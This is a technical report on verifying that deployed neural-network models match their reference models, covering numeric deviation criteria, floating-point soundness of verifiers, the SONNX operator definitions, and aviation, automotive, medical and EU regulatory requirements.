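| Texas Instruments TMS570 | Texas Instruments | INT16 | Yes |
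| Texas Instruments TMS570 | Texas Instruments | FP32, two numbers at a time | Yes |

The build that failed used fused multiply-add. The outputs matched with the strict option, which stops the compiler from using it. CompCert's builds matched even when optimised for speed, so optimisation in itself was not the problem.

The failed build would probably have passed the 2025 test easily. The paper does not report its deviation, but the earlier FP32 estimator deviated by less than a millionth on the same processor. The team rejected a build over a difference that probably amounted to a few grams. In this case, the fix required only a single compiler setting.

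The paper doesn't fully explain its four INT16 results. A 16-bit integer version could hardly match an FP32 model in every bit, so the team presumably compared it with a 16-bit version of the trained model. If so, the accuracy results apply to the INT16 builds only if they also came from that 16-bit version.

### Comparing the two criteria

To use an error budget, the team needs a correct formula for each requirement and a reference model with some margin. The mistake in the appendix shows that someone should check such formulas independently. A bit-exact comparison needs neither the formulas nor the margin, and anyone can judge the result, but the team has to control every detail of the arithmetic. Valot and colleagues noted in 2025 that an earlier exact implementation of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance was costly because so many parts of the software affect the result.

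Controlling the arithmetic can also slow the model down, according to figures collected in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Intel's mathematics library gives identical results from run to run only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Intel warns that keeping the instruction type fixed can more than halve the speed. On GPUs, rewriting the routines so that they always add in the same order reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%.

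Repeating a result can be much easier on identical hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested language models on NVIDIA GPUs without turning on any deterministic settings. Outputs matched bit for bit as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, routines and division of work between GPUs stayed the same, except with a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. A team could therefore run its full test programme on copies of the product's computer. The helicopter team took on the harder task of matching the output of a different machine.

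The criteria also differ in the hardware they allow. With an error budget, a team can use any processor and number format that keep the error within the limit, and can switch suppliers without redesigning the arithmetic. Requiring bit-exact output rules out any chip that cannot reproduce the reference model's operations, including one that always uses fused instructions when the reference does not.

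In return, a bit-exact comparison can expose faults too small for a tolerance check to detect, such as most of the arithmetic mistakes Chen inserted, as long as they change an output in the test.

Both helicopter papers checked the deployed model on a finite set of samples. By the 3/n rule, 4,288 independent samples within the limit give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,400 inputs exceed it. For the 2,110 bit-exact samples, the figure is about 1 in 700. Samples from similar flights are not fully independent, so the assurance is weaker than these figures suggest. In 2025, Valot and colleagues suggested stating the acceptable probability of exceeding the limit along with the limit, and noted that the original test set may not be the right one for this purpose.

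A larger margin gives more reason to trust the model on untested inputs. The FP32 weight estimator would exceed the corrected limit only if it deviated over 4,000 times more on a new input than on any tested one. The FP16 version does not have such a large margin. When the output is bit-exact, the main reason for confidence is that a difference in rounding usually affects many outputs. If a build computed only 1% of outputs differently, the chance of 2,110 independent samples all matching would be less than one in a billion.

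The comparison could still miss a fault that occurs only in rare conditions, such as a sum that exceeds the largest storable number. The 2026 team therefore separately calculated the range of every layer's values and confirmed that each range fits its number format.

The deviation check does not require true values under either criterion, so a team can easily extend it to thousands of unlabelled flights or to computer-generated inputs at the edges of the operating range.

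### What the helicopter models do not show about vision models

The helicopter models are small and return a single number. A small deviation in a weight estimate is always a small error, but a small deviation in a classifier's output can change the label. The 2025 paper extends the method to classifiers and object detectors but does not test it on either.

The engineer can calculate a classifier's budget from its score gaps. Suppose the reference model labels 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly and the requirement is 9,000, so the target can lose up to 200 correct labels. A label cannot change if its score gap exceeds 2e. The engineer sorts the 9,200 correct images by score gap and finds the 201st smallest. If that gap is 0.05, any e below 0.025 keeps at least 9,000 images correct. This budget covers only overall accuracy, so a requirement on pedestrians needs its own budget, calculated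 from images of pedestrians.

For an object detector, the method moves the corners of each predicted box by e in the worst direction and recalculates the overlap with the true box (shared area divided by total area). If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is 80 by 80, inside it and sharing one corner, the overlap is 0.64. Moving the opposite corner inwards by 5 pixels in each direction reduces the overlap to 0.56, and moving it by 10 pixels reduces it to 0.49. If the required overlap is 0.5, the detection then no longer counts. This calculation does not cover changes in which boxes are kept after sorting, as happened in Li's example, so the box scores need a budget too.

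The results for number formats don't carry over from one model to another either, so each model needs its own limit. The weight estimator failed with 12-bit integers and the load model with 14-bit integers, so both would very probably fail with 8-bit integers, although many image classifiers keep their accuracy with them.

A guaranteed limit on the deviation is harder to obtain for deeper networks. In *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024) calculated how far rounding errors could grow as they pass through ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. The calculated limit grew so much from layer to layer that they judged the method useless for deep networks. *TAO* (2025) also calls such calculations impractical for deep models. It limits the error of each operation separately and sets further thresholds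 from representative inputs, so the result again depends on a sample.

A large vision model also usually needs a GPU or an AI accelerator, whereas the 2025 team's models were small enough to run as generated plain C code, compiled without optimisation. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that programmers can hardly reproduce the optimisations on GPUs and accelerators without the manufacturer's own libraries. Those libraries provide little information about the order of operations, which a level 2 description has to specify.

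Geyer and colleagues at Airbus suggest changing the arithmetic instead. They required the deployed model to give the same top label as the 32-bit model on every test image. An 8-bit ResNet-18 did so on only 85.8% of images. They then tried fixed-point numbers, which store each value as a whole number of equal steps, so the order of addition makes no difference. With steps of 1/8,192 and correct rounding, ResNet-18 matched every label. When they cut off the extra digits after each multiplication instead of rounding, it needed steps 256 times finer to match every label.

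They estimate that a reprogrammable chip could classify 1,106 images per second with fixed-point numbers, compared with 243 with floating-point numbers of similar precision. They calculated these speeds from the size of the circuits and did not measure them on a working system. Matching labels is also a weaker result than bit-exact output. But a team could make the fixed-point version its reference model and test it on a workstation. If the chip follows the same rounding rules, it should reproduce the tested outputs exactly, even though it adds the numbers in a different order.

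## What can be proved about the deployed model

Every check so far compares outputs on a finite set of inputs, so a flip could still occur on an input that nobody tried. A proof can cover every input in a whole region. Programs called neural-network verifiers produce such proofs automatically, but most assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the deployed model rounds its results.

### What a verifier proves

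Most verifiers try to prove robustness, which means that every input within a small distance ε of a given input x gets the same label as x. For a handwritten digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, the claim might be that the label stays "7" as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Such a proof doesn't show that "7" is correct, and it doesn't cover other images or larger changes.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the network's values from the first layer to the last. Suppose the lead of the top class over its nearest rival is a + b − c, and the verifier has computed that, for all the allowed pixel changes, a lies between 2 and 3, b between 1 and 2, and c between 0 and 2. The lead is then at least 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and at most 3 + 2 − 0 = 5. Because it is always positive, none of the allowed changes can make the model choose the rival.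 The helicopter team used the same method to check that each layer's values fit their number format.

If the lower limit had been negative, the check would have been inconclusive. The method calculates the limits as if a, b and c could all take their worst values together, but they depend on the same pixels, so the true range may be narrower. More elaborate verifiers track these dependencies to get tighter limits.

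A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim. Soundness matters more for safety evidence, because an unsound verifier can certify an input that is not robust, while an incomplete one leaves some robust inputs without a certificate.

### Two kinds of soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they always contain every output that the deployed model can give in its execution environment. One input can have several such outputs because the order of additions can vary between runs.

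The order of floating-point operations can change the result. A 64-bit floating-point number can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only even numbers just above that. If a computer calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, it rounds the first sum down to 2⁵³ and ends with 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic has to round too, so it rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up. Its result also depends on the order:

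| Order of calculation | Computer's output | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 1 | Exactly 1 |

Both intervals contain the correct answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound in either order. But if the verifier subtracts first and the device computes from left to right, the device outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and colleagues prove several general results about such sums.

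- The interval contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses.
- If the device always adds in one known order, and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule, the interval also contains the device's output.
- If the device may add in any order, some choices of input and verifier order give an interval that misses a possible output.
- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always find the lowest possible output, so a verifier cannot rely on either rule.

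The second result lets engineers obtain a valid proof, but only if they know the order of the additions. Without it, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the lowest and highest outputs. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method would solve it efficiently for long sums. The more elaborate verifiers have the same problem, because on a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it.

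### Eight verifiers tested

A person can build a model that behaves differently in a chosen execution environment. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on digit classifiers built this way. A practically sound verifier would not have certified these classifiers.

All ten set-ups passed the easiest of the three tests involving the order of addition, and four passed the second. None passed the third or any test involving a change of number precision. The researchers attribute the four successes on the second test to luck, such as a verifier happening to use wider intervals than it needed.

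These results show that the verifiers offer no guarantee for the deployed model, but not how often a certificate for an ordinary model is false, because the classifiers were designed to expose this weakness. The classifier in the hardest test behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried, so the verifiers missed a behaviour that is possible but that nobody observed.

### False certificates for ordinary networks

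In an earlier study, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found false certificates without altering the network. They trained two small image classifiers with a standard method for robust networks and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be sound and complete. For each classifier, they took 32 certified images and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they searched within the certified distance for an image that the classifier labelled differently.

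The search covered 320 cases across five implementations of convolution in PyTorch. It found a false certificate in 82 of them, with some in every implementation. Winograd convolution, the least accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82. The images were chosen to be at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for normal use.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger distance than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because the extra distance is not guaranteed to cover the rounding error. However, CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified none of the darkened digit images, so conservative verification alone might be enough to cover the error.

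*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this possibility on a cautious certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The paper still found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only for input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. The networks are usually certified for distances of 0.141 to 0.3. At those distances, a search around every certified test image found no false certificates for the ordinarily trained networks.

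The search could have missed some cases, but the result suggests that rounding rarely invalidates a certificate for an ordinary 32-bit network at a useful distance. But the certifier can't confirm this for a particular network because it doesn't account for rounding.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray therefore built a certifier that does. The ordinary version uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the top class's lead can change as the input changes. If the lead at the tested input is m, a change of size ε can reduce it by at most L × ε, so the label stays the same if m > L × ε.

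That reasoning fails for the deployed model because rounding can make the output jump by a small amount even between two almost identical inputs. Murray's version keeps L for the exact network and subtracts two allowances for rounding:

m − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ covers the rounding error at the tested input, where the device measured m. E₂ covers the largest rounding error at any input within distance ε. If m is 2.0, L is 4, ε is 0.3 and the allowances add up to 0.01, the result is 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.01 = 0.79, and the certificate holds.

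The allowances come from a standard limit on the rounding error in a sum of n products. The error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For the 784 pixels of a small digit image, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 is about 0.00005. The certifier calculates such a limit for each layer and carries it forward to the next. It also checks that no value can become too large to store.

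The limit holds for every order of addition, so the certifier doesn't need to know which order the device uses. This resolves the main difficulty that Szász and colleagues raised, but it means certifying fewer inputs. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for six networks.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
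| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measured how far the 32-bit version deviated, which made smaller rounding allowances possible. The loss on photographs is large because their input values are much larger relative to the change being certified, so the rounding allowance uses up more of the margin. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class character network has the same architecture and lost only about 1 percentage point.

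Certification takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that takes up to a few minutes. With 16-bit numbers, the certifier could not certify any inputs, because the factor for 784 products rises from 0.00005 to about 0.47, which makes the allowance larger than any realistic lead.

Murray tested the method on networks of fully connected layers and expects it to extend to ordinary convolutions, but it does not cover fused operators, manufacturers' special routines or low-precision accelerators, which are common in phones and vehicles. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is a Python program that has no proof of correctness.

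DeepPoly, an older verifier, also adds allowances for rounding, but they grow much faster. On the photographs, the share of images that it both certified and labelled correctly fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray's comparison left out part of the rounding. Murray classes DeepPoly as sound for floating-point execution, yet it was among the verifiers that failed two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. Engineers therefore need to know which precision, operations and orders of addition a proof covers, not just that a paper says its verifier handles floating point.

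### Proving properties of the code

Another approach is to verify the program that runs on the device. Software verifiers look for errors in ordinary C programs and account for floating-point rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

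On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them the code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference. They cannot yet provide a proof for a complete network, and because some of their answers are wrong, engineers cannot assume that even a successful result is correct.

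The study also shows why proofs about exact functions don't always hold for the code that computes them. In exact arithmetic, the softsign function, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x that is larger by 0.000003. A proof that relied on the function never falling would therefore be wrong for the program.

Other recent work includes rounding in the proof itself. *TorchLean* (2026) lets a developer write a model once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then either run it with 32-bit arithmetic reproduced bit for bit or prove limits on its rounding error. Its fast mode uses the computer's built-in floating-point arithmetic, which Lean cannot verify. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) starts from proofs that a machine controlled by a neural network stays safe indefinitely,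 and extends them to allow for limited precision in the sensors, the network's arithmetic and the controls. Such proofs cover the machine's behaviour, so they are closer to a safety requirement than proofs that the network's predicted label stays the same are.

Differential verification comes closest to proving that a deployed model agrees with its reference model. It calculates how much the outputs of a network and its pruned or quantised version can differ over a whole region of inputs. However, according to Murray, existing methods assume exact arithmetic for both versions, so they cover the intended effect of quantisation but not the device's rounding.

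### Arithmetic that is easier to prove things about

Engineers can also choose the deployed model's arithmetic to suit the proof.

**A fixed order of operations** makes interval arithmetic practically sound, provided the verifier copies the order exactly. *TAO* mentions a tool, FPRev, that works out the order in which a given combination of software and hardware adds numbers. Engineers could use such a tool to check the order the verifier assumes. Because enforcing a fixed order slows the computation, this option suits a small model on a simple processor better than a vision model on a GPU.

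**Integer arithmetic** gives the same result in any order of addition, as long as no sum overflows. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a route to practically sound verification.

Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. Then each product, and so each sum, is a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's error in a sum is always less than half that step, or about 0.002, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. Any two processors that meet this condition therefore get the same result, whatever order they add the products in.

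A proof about an integer model still has to include the runtime's rule for rounding between layers and show that no sum overflows. A proof about the original 32-bit network isn't enough, because quantisation changes the network. If these conditions are met, integer arithmetic is the most promising choice for a new product that needs a proof, because the verifier doesn't have to consider different orders of addition.

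**Generated C code** lets engineers read the model's calculation. The helicopter team built its 2026 model in Scade, a modelling tool whose code generator is qualified for avionics, so the team did not have to unit-test the generated code. emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026) announces a free tool that turns ONNX files into plain C with a fixed control flow and memory layout. *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, the programme of a 2026 DATE workshop, describes Aidge, an open-source framework that records each change made to the model's graph between training and deployment.

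Engineers can review such code and trace each part to the original model, which is hard to do with a manufacturer's closed library. But a compiler can still change the rounding, as happened with fused instructions in one helicopter build. Manino and colleagues' results also show that automatic tools cannot yet prove the code of a whole network correct.

### SONNX: a stricter version of ONNX

All of these methods need a more exact definition of the calculation than an ONNX file gives, which is partly why Manino and colleagues turned to C. A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing the planned safety profile, a restricted version of the format with precise rules. Its members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA. According to DATE's *SONNX*, the summary of a 2026 conference talk, the group wants to meet the needs of safety-critical industries without departing from the ONNX standard.

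The group's first verified operators appeared in 2026. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code repository for one of its papers, defines operators such as addition and the sigmoid function in three stages:

1. A document explains the operator in words, formulas and examples, and lists the restrictions that SONNX adds.
2. A formal definition in Why3, a program for checking proofs, states the mathematical result without any detail of the implementation.
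3. A second Why3 version works on arrays laid out as in C. A proof shows that it computes what the mathematical definition requires, and Why3 then produces C code from it.

For addition, the second stage is the rule that each number in the result is the sum of the two numbers in the same position. The third is a program that loops through the arrays and adds them. The proof can rule out mistakes such as reading past the end of an array or mixing up the order of the dimensions, which cause some of the silent conversion faults found in practice. But proving that a program adds the right numbers does not by itself bound the rounding error across a whole network.

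*Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, another member of the group, describes a second 2026 paper on whole ONNX graphs. The paper's mathematical definition allows operations to run in different orders, and a proof shows that a concrete implementation always gives one correct result. So far, the only complete network in the operator repository is a logistic regression, which amounts to a single layer.

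In their 2026 paper, Valot and colleagues call the SONNX approach promising but raise several objections. Valot also co-wrote the SONNX paper they discuss. They argue that a profile is useful in aviation only if qualified tools can read it, write it and generate code from it. They describe SONNX as a proprietary format without wide adoption. They also expect its strict operator definitions to rule out hardware-specific optimisations and make models much slower. The team instead used ordinary ONNX and defined the calculation in Scade.

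The objection about tools is the most serious for a project starting now, though Aidge's developers say they are already adopting the profile. Calling the format proprietary seems inconsistent with the group's aim of staying within the ONNX standard. Whether the loss of speed is acceptable depends on the product. Valot and colleagues say execution time was not a problem for their small model, but a camera system that relies on a GPU could not give up its optimised routines.

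Such a system could still use the verified code for testing. Critical Software suggests running it as a trusted reference and comparing its outputs with the optimised version's. The reference can be slow because it never runs in the product. It would be a better-defined standard than a training framework, but the evidence for the optimised version would still come from tests on a finite set of inputs.

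## What standards require, and when a change reopens the evidence

Regulators and standards bodies in several industries ask for evidence about the deployed model. None of the provisions below sets a maximum acceptable deviation from the reference model, so the developer has to propose a limit, such as an error budget or a bit-exact match, and justify it.

A law binds everyone it covers, while guidance describes what a regulator expects but allows other methods. An industry standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires it.

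| Field | Document | Force | Part that bears on the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Objectives IMP-01 to IMP-12 |
| Aviation | EASA's proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 | Draft | AI assurance |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Development of the "machine learning constituent" |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Industry standard | Part 6 on software tests, Part 8 on confidence in tools |
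| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Industry specification | Verification, tools and operation of AI systems |
| Cars | UN Regulation 156 | Binding in countries that apply it | Software updates |
| Medical devices, US | Quality system and premarket rules | Binding | Validation on representative devices, review of changes |
| Medical devices, US | FDA guidance on software changes | Guidance | Changes of compiler, driver or library |
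| Medical devices, EU | Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Annex I, section 17 |
| Space | ECSS machine learning handbook | Guidance | Testing after optimisation |
| Several fields | EU AI Act | Binding, with staggered dates | Articles 9 and 15 |

### Aviation: twelve implementation objectives

EASA's concept paper has the most detailed requirements. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The agency can still apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and the applicant will handle an open question. The paper calls the reference model the "trained model" and the deployed model the "inference model".

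The first three objectives concern requirements. Under IMP-01, the applicant writes down the expected tolerances along with limits on memory and worst-case running time. IMP-02 requires checking these requirements and the model description, and IMP-03 requires passing any new requirements to the people assessing the system's safety.

IMP-04 requires the applicant to identify each conversion and optimisation step, the tools and hardware that perform it, and its effect on the model. EASA accepts an optimisation at this stage only if it does not affect the model's behaviour or performance. The applicant has to move any other optimisation back to the training stage and verify its effect there.

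EASA's examples of optimisations include fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution. Both usually change the output numbers, so "no impact" can only mean no impact beyond the tolerances stated under IMP-01, which EASA's suggested method of compliance mentions. An 8-bit conversion that changes 4% of the labels would be very unlikely to qualify. The developer would then have to verify the quantised network itself rather than rely on the original model having passed.

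Under IMP-05, the applicant develops the software and hardware according to existing aviation guidance. That guidance covers custom and reprogrammable chips, but EASA acknowledges that it doesn't account for GPUs and AI accelerators, whose internal scheduling can vary from run to run. This gap affects applicants who want to fly a large vision model, because they will probably need a GPU or an AI accelerator to run it.

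Under Objective IMP-06, the applicant should verify that conversion, optimisation and coding have preserved a defined list of model properties. EASA expects this to need special techniques such as formal proof. Under Objective IMP-07, the applicant should identify how the training platform differs from the platform used to verify the deployed model, and assess how those differences could affect the deployed model's behaviour. EASA's examples include differences in mathematical libraries and machine learning frameworks. IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target device.

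The remaining objectives require tests of the deployed model:

- **IMP-08:** Measure its performance on the test data, and explain any difference from the trained model's results.
- **IMP-09:** Check that it remains stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise.
- **IMP-10:** Check its robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog.
- **IMP-11:** Test it against its requirements on the target device, then inside its subsystem with the sensors connected.
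- **IMP-12:** Confirm that the verification is complete.

A buyer of a finished model still has to show that it works on the buyer's own hardware. If a supplier delivers a compiled library that it has already verified on some platform, EASA drops IMP-01 to IMP-05 but keeps IMP-06 to IMP-11.

### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to the agency's summary, the proposal contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual parts of aviation.

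In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that regulators could ask applicants about training data, edge cases, human oversight and monitoring in service. None covers what happened to the model between training and installation, although EASA includes configuration control in its definition of AI assurance. A regulator who used only this list could miss a fault introduced when the model was converted.

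According to the same paper, EASA would not necessarily require an organisation to qualify an AI-based tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This would apply to an AI agent that ports models to new chips, like the one Wu and colleagues built. If nobody independently verifies the model the agent converts, EASA would expect the organisation to qualify the agent to a level that matches the risk.

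**ED-324/ARP6983** is a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control from committees of EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE International, an engineering society. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard on developing and certifying AI for aircraft and ground equipment.

The standard was still a draft in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page lists a meeting for 7 December and a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are targeted for June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without official examples.

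This is later than the committee planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second ballot was due in March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September 2025.

The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. It also applies only to software at levels C to E on aviation's scale, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. This limit excludes any function whose failure could directly cause a crash.

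In the draft, the committee treats a model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent", so the same evidence should cover image preparation and the network. It also treats supporting hardware, including sensors and graphics processors, as "random hardware". If this means assessing only random failures, the assessment would miss a processor that rounds differently from the development machine, because that processor has not failed. However, Valot and colleagues say that both the draft and EASA's paper include objectives to confirm that a model keeps its trained performance in the target environment.

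Other authorities are at an earlier stage. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition that the UK Civil Aviation Authority put out for consultation, finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates verification methods and reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

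### Cars: test environments, tools and updates

ISO 26262 is the main standard for preventing dangerous failures in car electronics. Part 6 contains a rule close to EASA's IMP-07. Engineers who test software outside its target environment must analyse how the two environments differ, then use that analysis to choose further tests on the target.

Part 8 deals with software tools. A carmaker first asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or hide one. A fault in a model converter or compiler could. The carmaker then asks how likely later work is to prevent or catch such an error. If the likelihood is high, the tool needs no qualification. If it is low, the carmaker needs evidence that the tool is trustworthy, for example from tests of the tool or a review of how its maker developed it.

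A thorough comparison of the reference and deployed models can therefore replace qualifying the converter. This helps carmakers, who can rarely inspect a chip maker's compiler. But the comparison has to be repeated whenever the converter produces a new build.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this framework to AI, with chapters on verification, operation and confidence in AI development tools. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) is an information report that contains more advice but no mandatory requirements.

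UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates. It is binding for vehicle approval in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it, but not in the United States. Before sending an update, the manufacturer has to confirm that the update is compatible with each target vehicle's configuration and assess whether it affects safety or an approved system. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle has to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation does not require manufacturers to compare a model's predictions before and after an update, so a manufacturer that wants this check has to add it.

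### Medical devices

Since February 2026, US quality rules for medical devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative product, such as the first production units or their equivalents, and to record why they chose those units. Results from a workstation alone would therefore be weak evidence for a handheld scanner, unless the manufacturer can show the two are equivalent.

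A manufacturer also has to seek new clearance when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2017 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, published guidance on software changes, including changes to a program's supporting "infrastructure", such as switching compilers, drivers or libraries. The manufacturer assesses whether such a change creates or alters a risk of significant harm. If it does not, the manufacturer can usually document the decision without a new submission.

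FDA guidance from December 2024 lets the maker of an AI device seek approval for future changes in advance. The maker describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks. In principle, such a plan could cover a new runtime or chip, using differential testing with a limit on how far predictions may deviate. The FDA would then review that limit before the maker applied it.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use. Manufacturers must state the minimum hardware, and those who make software for phones or tablets must take the platform's features into account. An app maker who supports "any recent phone" must therefore show that the app works on very different chips.

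Many manufacturers also follow IEC 62304, a standard for medical software. It classes third-party software such as a runtime as "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer records the exact version of such software, specifies the hardware and software it needs, and reviews the list of known faults published by its maker. This review would expose a fault that other users had reported, but not one that nobody had noticed.

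### Space and the EU AI Act

A handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) recommends testing a model again after optimising it for flight hardware. The handbook supports ECSS standards but contains no requirements of its own, so an engineer who wants a supplier to run this test has to write it into the contract.

The EU AI Act applies across industries. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds the provider defined in advance. The technical documentation must describe the intended hardware and the relevant software and firmware versions.

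These articles do not mention comparing the reference model with the deployed model, but a provider who declares an accuracy figure for a product needs evidence that the figure applies to the version customers receive.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set its rules to apply from August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the amended text before relying on either pair of dates. The Commission was also still drafting guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft was open for comment until 23 June 2026.

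Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The Act instead amends the laws that cover them, so that future rules under those laws take the Act's requirements into account. This is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

A "substantial modification" after release requires a new conformity assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A runtime update that lowered accuracy below the declared figure could meet this definition even if nobody changed the model.

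*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that providers update their assurance case when they retrain or retune a model, when data pipelines change, or when operating conditions shift. The list does not include a new driver or processor, so such a change would be easy to overlook. The paper also suggests that providers declare any non-deterministic components, so that test laboratories know how much variation to expect.

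### Changes that leave the model file untouched

Manufacturers often identify a released model by its checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. If one bit of the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. But the checksum doesn't detect changes outside the file. A new driver, runtime or chip revision can change the model's arithmetic, and an operating-system update can replace the image decoder.

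The product's maker may not control when these changes happen. Google, for example, offers LiteRT as part of Google Play services, which updates it separately from the apps that use it. An app developer who wants a fixed runtime has to include a copy in the app. Even then, the phone's maker decides when to update the operating system and drivers.

Change control therefore has to cover the whole execution environment. EASA's objective CM-01 is to keep version records, agree baselines, control changes and be able to reproduce results. The suggested items to track include all the datasets and the tools that transformed them. For a deployed model, the record also needs to include the compiler and its settings, the runtime, drivers, operating system, firmware and exact chip revision. A manufacturer can combine these into one environment identifier and attach it to each test result. If a device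 reports an identifier that isn't attached to any test results, the evidence for that device is incomplete.

### Stored inputs and start-up tests

An identifier shows that something changed, but not whether the change affects predictions. To check this, the device can store a few test inputs and the approved version's outputs for them. After an update or at start-up, it runs the model on those inputs and compares the new outputs with the stored ones. Cryptographic modules run similar known-answer tests before they encrypt anything.

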